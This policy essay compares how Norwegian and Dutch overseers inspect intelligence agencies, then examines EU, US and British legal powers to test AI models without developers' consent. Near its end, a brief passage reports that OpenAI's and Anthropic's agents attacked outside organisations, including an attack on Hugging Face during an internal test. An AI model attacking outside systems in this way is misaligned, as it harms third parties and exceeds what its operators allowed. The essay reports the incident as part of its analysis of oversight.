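At the Norwegian Intelligence Service, which collects foreign intelligence, the committee and its staff have their own access cards and a room with several workstations. The committee does not tell the service about its searches, but the service runs the systems and could presumably log the searches. When US Senate investigators worked on the CIA's computers, the CIA could see what they did. The secrecy of the Norwegian committee's searches therefore depends on what the service records and who reads those records.

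A case from 2025 shows why it helps for overseers to check for themselves. The Police Security Service (PST), Norway's domestic agency, had published an article on its intranet containing information about a former source, which only a few employees should have been able to see. The committee criticised PST, which replied that it took the matter seriously and would learn from it. Two months later the committee found the article still there. PST then removed it, checked all similar articles and blamed technical problems for the delay. An overseer that relied on written answers might have closed the case after the first reply.

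The EOS Committee also discovered that PST had kept metadata, such as who took part and when, from hundreds of intercepted conversations between lawyers and their clients. PST had a legal duty to delete this material and did so by December. The committee has not described how it found the metadata, so it is hard to tell whether the search took technical skill.

Some checks need no technical skill. The committee regularly asks for images showing where PST has pointed its hidden cameras and compares them with the court's permission. In one case, the image included a social meeting place that PST had not mentioned to the judge.

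### The e-mail subject lines

The Norwegian Intelligence Service copies communications that cross the country's border through fibre-optic cables. With a court's permission, it may store metadata in bulk for up to 18 months, but it may store the content of messages only for specific targets that a court has approved. An e-mail's subject line tells a reader what the message is about, and both the service and the committee consider it content. Software tends to treat it as metadata, however, because internet standards separate it from the body of the message.

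The EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025) describes how the service broke this rule. On 20 December 2024 the committee asked how the system distinguished metadata from content. In January the service switched off a module that had been storing subject lines. By April it had identified two more, but it disabled the last of the responsible functions only around the start of September. It deleted the data that month without first measuring how much it had stored, so nobody can now say how many e-mails were affected. The committee criticised the unlawful storage and the slow response.

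Nils Andreas Stensønes, the head of the service, insisted in a letter attached to the report that the service's internal control had found the problem. The committee's question came only weeks earlier and may have prompted someone to check, but the published record does not establish this. There is also no sign that the committee found the subject lines in its own searches, although it had access to the systems. The case is therefore weak evidence for the value of direct access, and somewhat better evidence for the value of staff who know enough to ask how the software sorts its data.

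The system was also hard to understand, even with access. The service must keep a list of all the types of metadata it stores, and the committee could read it. But the list was very long, gave too little information to assess every type of data, and changed regularly without adequate documentation. The committee has asked the service to add functions that would make the system easier to check, and the service was still developing them in 2025. Tekna (2025), a union for Norwegian scientists and engineers, argued that the official evaluation of the intelligence law was too narrow and should test whether the system can really be checked technically.

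In February 2026 the Norwegian parliament's scrutiny committee summarised the report's criticism and the service's reply in *Innst. 119 S (2025–2026)* and recommended no further action.

### Prior approval and later review in the Netherlands

The Dutch system divides oversight between two bodies. One of them, TIB, reviews ministers' decisions to let the civilian intelligence agency (AIVD) or the military one (MIVD) use intrusive powers such as hacking or tapping. TIB usually has to decide whether the minister's permission is lawful before the operation begins, and the agency cannot go ahead if TIB finds it unlawful. At least two of TIB's three members must be experienced judges, and the third has been a technical expert. TIB works from the agency's request but can ask for more information or a presentation. It ruled on 4,445 requests in 2024 and on more in 2025.

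CTIVD checks whether the agencies follow the rules during and after an operation. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, it has direct access to all relevant information and systems at the agencies. It can enter their premises, hire experts and question employees under oath. Its investigators often read policies and recorded communications in the systems, then ask employees to explain them.

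TIB can stop an unlawful operation before it harms anyone, but it must judge a plan the agency wrote. A technical member can recognise that a proposed hack might damage a company's network, or that a request describes the method too vaguely. CTIVD can see what the agency did, though by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

At least twice a year, CTIVD takes a sample from the agencies' systems to check how they decided whether to report software flaws that the software's maker does not know about. An agency that finds such a flaw may want to keep it secret and use it for hacking, but that leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. The agencies are supposed to report a flaw unless they have good reason not to. Reviewing these decisions would be hard without someone who could judge how dangerous each flaw was.

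CTIVD had 30 people in early 2026, including its members, and a budget of about €4 million (roughly $4.5 million). Its staff have legal, technical and operational backgrounds, but the annual report does not give the share with technical training.

Direct access can also make a favourable finding more believable. In February 2026 CTIVD reported that neither agency had investigated anyone merely for criticising the government's coronavirus policy. CTIVD could search for missing cases itself, whereas Britain's intelligence committee relied on lists GCHQ had compiled when it cleared that agency in 2013.

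### Bert Hubert's resignation and the temporary law

Bert Hubert, a software entrepreneur, resigned as TIB's technical member in September 2022, while the government was preparing a temporary law on cyber operations. The agencies wanted to move faster against hackers working for foreign states, who can switch to a new server before an agency gets permission to follow them. Hubert objected that the bill would remove much of the advance technical review that had been his job, and he criticised it publicly after he left.

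The law took effect on 1 July 2024 and covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes and the handling of bulk datasets. In these investigations, the head of an agency can now authorise staff to explore a computer system before hacking it, without TIB's approval. TIB also no longer reviews the technical risks of hacking. CTIVD supervises both instead, along with the agencies' power to add a target's new devices or accounts to an existing permission. For the first time, CTIVD's rulings in these areas bind the agencies. CTIVD and TIB may also share their findings with each other.

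CTIVD was not ready for the new work. The government had promised it ten extra full-time posts in 2022, but it had no room for most of the new staff until it moved into a second office in April 2025. Its binding oversight was fully in place only on 1 October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. In June 2025, ministers told parliament that the agencies were not yet using the law in full, so the delay may have held back some of the new powers as well as the checks on them.

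The agencies did the first review of the law themselves. Ministers sent the results to parliament in December 2025 in *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), with separate letters from CTIVD and TIB. CTIVD said that it still had little experience of binding oversight, and that any future overseer would need enough money, staff, office space and computing equipment.

Hubert was right that the law would shrink the technical member's job, but this does not prove that oversight became weaker overall. An agency often cannot foresee the technical risks of a hack when it writes the request, and CTIVD can examine them as they arise. CTIVD can also now order an agency to comply, which it could not do when Hubert resigned. However, a later order cannot undo damage to a computer whose owner the agency was not investigating. CTIVD's binding oversight became complete too recently to show whether it makes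 up for the technical member's smaller role.

The government plans to introduce a permanent replacement for the main intelligence law of 2017 and to merge TIB and CTIVD into a single body that would approve operations, supervise them and handle complaints. The coalition parties promised in their January 2026 agreement to speed up the work, and ministers were still preparing the bill that spring. TIB and CTIVD helped to develop the plan and want the new body to have binding powers. The new body could compare each request with what the agency then did. But it would also have to review operations it had approved itself, and might be reluctant to admit a mistake.

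### Foreign partners, secret findings and slow repairs

Neither country's overseers can see everything. Norway's EOS Committee has no right to see what the intelligence service classes as "particularly sensitive information", which includes the identities of human sources and some operations abroad. Parliament made this exception in 1999 and upheld it in 2017, although the oversight law does not mention it. The committee receives regular updates on how much information is in this category, and can see the material once the service no longer classes it that way.

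Foreign partners create a larger gap in oversight. The Norwegian service can ask a partner to collect information on its behalf, but the committee cannot search the partner's computers. In 2025 the committee urged the service to ensure that partners stop almost immediately when told to and report any breach of the service's instructions. CTIVD describes a similar gap in the Netherlands, where the agencies exchange large amounts of data with foreign services but CTIVD's powers end at the border. Overseers from eight countries, including Norway and the Netherlands, meet regularly to compare methods, but national laws prevent them from discussing secret operations.

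Some findings never reach the public. In June 2025 CTIVD completed a report on how the AIVD treated a man named Nissi, and showed it only to a parliamentary committee that handles secret matters. In Norway, people who complain about surveillance learn only whether the oversight committee found grounds for criticism. In 2025 the committee proposed giving a fuller explanation in one case against PST, but PST refused, and PST's decision on what is secret binds the committee.

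Correcting problems can also take years. In 2016 the Norwegian committee criticised PST for keeping records on people long after they had died. PST introduced a program in January 2017 to flag such records for review. In 2025 the committee found more such records, which PST still held partly because the program had a fault. The committee can criticise PST but cannot order it to do anything.

The Dutch overseers have had similar trouble with ministers. In urgent cases an agency may begin an operation with a minister's spoken permission, but must submit the written request to TIB immediately. In July 2024 TIB and CTIVD complained that the AIVD had failed to do so in most cases over the previous six months. Each day of delay makes it harder to destroy everything the agency has collected if TIB rejects the request. The minister replied 14 months later that the variety of urgent situations made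 "immediately" difficult to define.

### The agencies' objections

Norwegian law addresses the agencies' main worries about security and workload. The committee's members and staff hold the highest security clearances, may not seek more secret information than they need, and must disrupt the services' work as little as possible. A service can check a report for secrets and factual errors before publication. These rules remove most of the reasons for keeping overseers out, though every additional person with access adds some risk of a leak.

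Stensønes complained less about the committee's access than about how obeying the law affected intelligence collection. He wrote that the measures taken over the subject lines had made the collection system less effective, and that the system had already helped avert a serious terrorist threat. But he put full compliance ahead of these concerns, and acknowledged that his service's credibility depended on effective democratic oversight.

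The committee reviewed court rulings on secret searches, phone tapping and similar methods in terrorism and espionage cases. It found that 91% of PST's requests concerned preventive work, in which PST needs less evidence of a crime than in a criminal investigation. Legislators had expected PST to use these methods for prevention only "to a very limited extent". PST objected to the finding, saying that foreign agencies often share information on condition that nobody uses it as evidence in court, which limits PST's ability to open a criminal case.

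PST also pointed out that the committee had known about this trend for years. From 2006 to 2013 the committee checked every use of these methods and repeatedly noted that PST was using them more than legislators had intended, but it did not criticise PST. The committee may have thought that the courts or parliament should decide the matter, since judges had approved the requests. PST could later cite this lack of criticism to defend itself, much as Cheney used Rockefeller's silence. The committee had full access in those years, so missing information cannot explain why it held back.

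### What the law achieved and what the technologists achieved

Most of the clearest results came from the overseers' legal right of access. The Norwegian committee used it to find the intranet article, the lawyers' calls and the unmentioned meeting place. A lawyer with a login could probably have found at least the article and the meeting place. The technologists' contribution is harder to measure because the overseers do not publish who made each discovery. It probably includes the question about metadata, the criticism of the unusable list and CTIVD's checks on software flaws. CTIVD's continuing study of the agencies' data systems also led it to open separate investigations of bulk datasets and artificial intelligence.

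Hubert's case suggests that technical experts lose much of their influence when the law takes away the decision they advise on. The Norwegian committee has a strong right of access but few people to use it, while Britain's AI Security Institute has many technical staff but no right to inspect a developer's internal records.

Overseers with access and expertise can also have close ties to the services they oversee. The Norwegian committee's chair left in February 2025 to become justice minister, with responsibility for PST. Her successor, Grete Faremo, and the deputy chair, Kristin Krohn Devold, are both former defence ministers and so were once responsible for the intelligence service. Olav Lysne, the committee's technologist, led the inquiry whose proposals formed the basis of the bulk collection system. All three signed the report that criticised the intelligence service in November 2025,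 although their backgrounds might have led them to sympathise with the services. Lysne's inquiry had concluded years earlier that a subject line is part of an e-mail's content.

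## Legal powers to test AI models without the developer's consent

Norway's oversight committee can search an intelligence service's systems without asking permission. Neither the American nor the British institute has a comparable right over developers' models, but the European Commission, the European Union's executive, gained one on 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. Its AI Office handles most of this work.

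### From an expert alert to a test

In the Commission's published text of the Act, Article 90 covers warnings from experts, Article 91 covers requests for information and Article 92 covers tests. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the Union.

The warnings come from a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the Union as a whole or meets the criteria for systemic risk. Under the rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the panel must agree to the alert, which must set out the facts and reasons. The AI Office may then investigate but does not have to.

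Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires the developer to keep, and for any other information needed to check that the developer is following the rules. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs.

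The AI Office can test a model under Article 92 to check whether a developer is following the Act, if the developer's answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the test, and can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

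Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must also ensure that technical limits do not materially hinder the test. On paper, this is far more access than the British institute gets by consent. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

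The Commission may require a developer to switch off logs that would record the testers' access, as far as necessary to keep the test confidential and sound. The Commission would then have to keep its own record in case something went wrong. The Senate's investigators had no right to have such logs switched off on the CIA's network.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skill, but cannot veto the appointment.

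### What the Commission must keep secret

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, obliges the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must store it securely and must delete it once they no longer need it. A separate paragraph preserves the Commission's right to issue warnings. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the article puts regulators at a disadvantage by letting them disclose information only where "strictly necessary", but that phrase limits what they may collect, not what they may disclose.

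The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. If the British institute counted as a regulator for this purpose, the Commission could send the institute findings about a model that the developer had withheld from it.

OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions, but a developer has no such contractual power over the Commission. The public might still learn little from a test, because neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish the results.

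### The price of refusing

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer with a turnover of €20 billion refused to let the Commission test its model, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the limit would be €15 million.

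*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. It gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing access, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to refusals too.

These are maximums. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

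Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. A developer that expected a damaging result might decide that the fine was worth paying, but the Commission has other powers. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. Losing European customers for several months could cost a developer far more than the fine.

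### What the Commission has done so far

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not delay these powers. The Commission's text of Articles 91, 92 and 101, updated to 27 July, shows no changes from the Omnibus.

Even so, the European Commission described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice" and planned to use its legal powers if the dialogues fell short. Talking first is reasonable, since an engineer can often clear up a misunderstanding in an hour. But it also means the AI Office will depend on developers' explanations for much of what it knows, as bank examiners do despite their legal powers.

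The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It did not ask every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. A developer that ignored a first request would receive a second before it risked a fine.

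In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the two companies had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, and that the AI Office had found these documents insufficient. If the companies' formal answers also fall short, the office will have grounds for a test. As of early December, no public account describes a compelled test.

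These attacks also exposed a possible gap in the law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same possibility. If the exemption is broad, the strongest testing power in these cases may apply mainly to models already released to the public.

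There is also evidence that the Act applies before a model is released. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission can block a model from entering the market. It would be odd to give the Commission that power without any means of examining the model first. But a developer could dispute this in court, and until a court rules, Article 92 is not a dependable replacement for the early access that the British institute gets by agreement.

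The AI Office has few people for this work. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people in July. The British institute, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

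The office has also struggled to hire. For a time it lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It has since appointed the adviser. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people across the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

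### Bills in the US Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the American bill that has advanced furthest, would not compel anyone to submit to a test. It would write the US institute into law, making it harder for a president to abolish or sideline. Representatives introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The full House had not yet voted on it when Transformer examined it in July.

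The committee put off changes to the institute's funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). House rules barred the bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. The Science Committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, supported amendments to raise the figure and thought it should perhaps be higher still (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The bill also calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and have more authority. Some lawmakers worry that the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety work, and have discussed moving the institute to another department, such as Energy.

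The draft Great American AI Act would make developers submit to private auditors. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each would have to retain at least one "independent verification organization" licensed by the institute to regularly assess whether the developer was doing enough to prevent catastrophes such as cyberattacks, biological attacks or a loss of control over AI. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

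The institute's budget would rise to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. This would give the institute money to supervise the auditors, but developers would be free to ignore the auditors' recommendations. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the draft also does not require government approval before a release.

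Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published the text on 4 June as a draft for comment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). It soon met opposition because it would override some state AI laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called that a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Transformer judged that the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

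Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most far-reaching proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy an advanced model and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The ban would probably matter more than the penalty, because a company with a model ready to sell could lose much more than $1 million for each day of delay.

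According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a newer bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Penalties would be up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, a small sum for the largest developers.

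### Britain's preference for international agreement

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill, and in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed among the gaps in British law that the institute has no power to require access to models. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. The institute therefore still tests models only with the developer's consent, and there is no date for changing this.

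There is a case for this order. A developer could respond to a purely British law by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere, since Britain is a smaller market than the EU. Developers would also find one set of shared rules easier to comply with than several conflicting ones.

But waiting leaves the institute exposed to a repeat of September, when Anthropic apparently complied with a White House request to withhold models from British testers. The request had no obvious legal force. If British law had required access, Anthropic would have had to weigh the request against a legal duty, which it could have cited in declining. Such a law would not have helped if Washington had imposed a binding export control, as it had on Mythos 5 in June. An agreement between the two governments would better protect the institute against export controls, but it would need American consent.

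### Auditors whom the developers hire

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the administration that contained commitments but no dates. In early December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

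The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also does not specify how much of a model or of the company's records they may see, who will pay them or who will receive their findings. In an ordinary audit, the company hires and pays the auditor, and its board reads the report first. If that happens here, the public and the US institute may learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

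| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who hears the findings | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU test under Article 92 | The Commission | Probably the Commission | The Commission | Yes, but it risks a fine |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | The developer, at least | No, if it is large enough |
| December 2026 accord | The developer | Probably the developer | Not specified | Yes |

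Under the accord, auditors will have much the same incentives as those in Gujarat who falsely passed polluting plants, because the company they judge can replace them with someone more lenient. Licensing might help a little, since an auditor who lost its licence would lose all its clients, but a similar threat was not enough in Gujarat. The accord could easily adopt the experiment's remedies by having the companies pay into a common fund and the institute assign auditors to them at random.

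One advantage of the accord over a bill is speed. Six companies could have auditors at work in January, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more than a year old. Microsoft, which has an agreement with the US institute, is not among the six.

### Objections to compulsion

Critics worry that developers forced by law to cooperate would do only what the law required. Developers now sometimes give the British institute early prototypes, versions of models without safeguards and their engineers' time, all of which are hard to specify in a statute. A resentful developer could supply a working interface without explaining its quirks.

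This is a serious objection, but the EU's experience so far does not support it. Developers kept talking to the AI Office as its powers approached, and Virkkunen excused some of them from the first requests because of that contact. A legal power may encourage voluntary cooperation, since a developer that helps can hope to avoid a formal demand. It could also encourage leniency, if the office began to spare companies because they were pleasant to deal with. Relying on goodwill has its own weakness, since it did not keep American models coming to Britain in September.

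Developers worry more about leaks, with good reason, because a public office with 40 specialists may be easier to break into than the developer. Article 78's duties of secure storage and deletion reduce this risk but cannot remove it. The risk also depends on how the Commission tests. It can demand the weights, but it could often learn enough by running the model, with logging switched off, on the developer's computers, so that no copy of the weights leaves them.

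The Commission can make little use of a right to test models if it lacks the skill to test them. It can hire outside experts, but many of the best evaluators have recent contracts with developers, and the Commission must consider those contracts when it judges their independence. Even METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments, has worked under confidentiality agreements with OpenAI. If the Commission judged independence too strictly, it could be left with experts who have never tested an unreleased model. But the rule still allows it to hire experts with such contracts, and it would be sensible to treat an unpaid confidentiality agreement differently from a consultancy fee.

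Delay is the hardest objection to answer. The AI Office was still asking for documents in mid-October, seven weeks after its first requests. In that time OpenAI and Anthropic had released a total of five models, including Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Luna. The office can test a model for compliance only after the developer's answers have proved insufficient, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The office can skip that step if it is investigating a systemic risk, but it must still consult the board, state its reasons and give the developer time to provide access.

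Developers fear that finished models will have to wait for overworked testers. The EU's law largely avoids this because developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would carry a greater risk of delay, since developers could not sell a model until they had complied with the testing programme. Congress could reduce that risk by giving testers a fixed deadline, after which the developer could release the model. The government would need enough staff to meet the deadline, and both the EU's AI Office and the US institute are short of staff.
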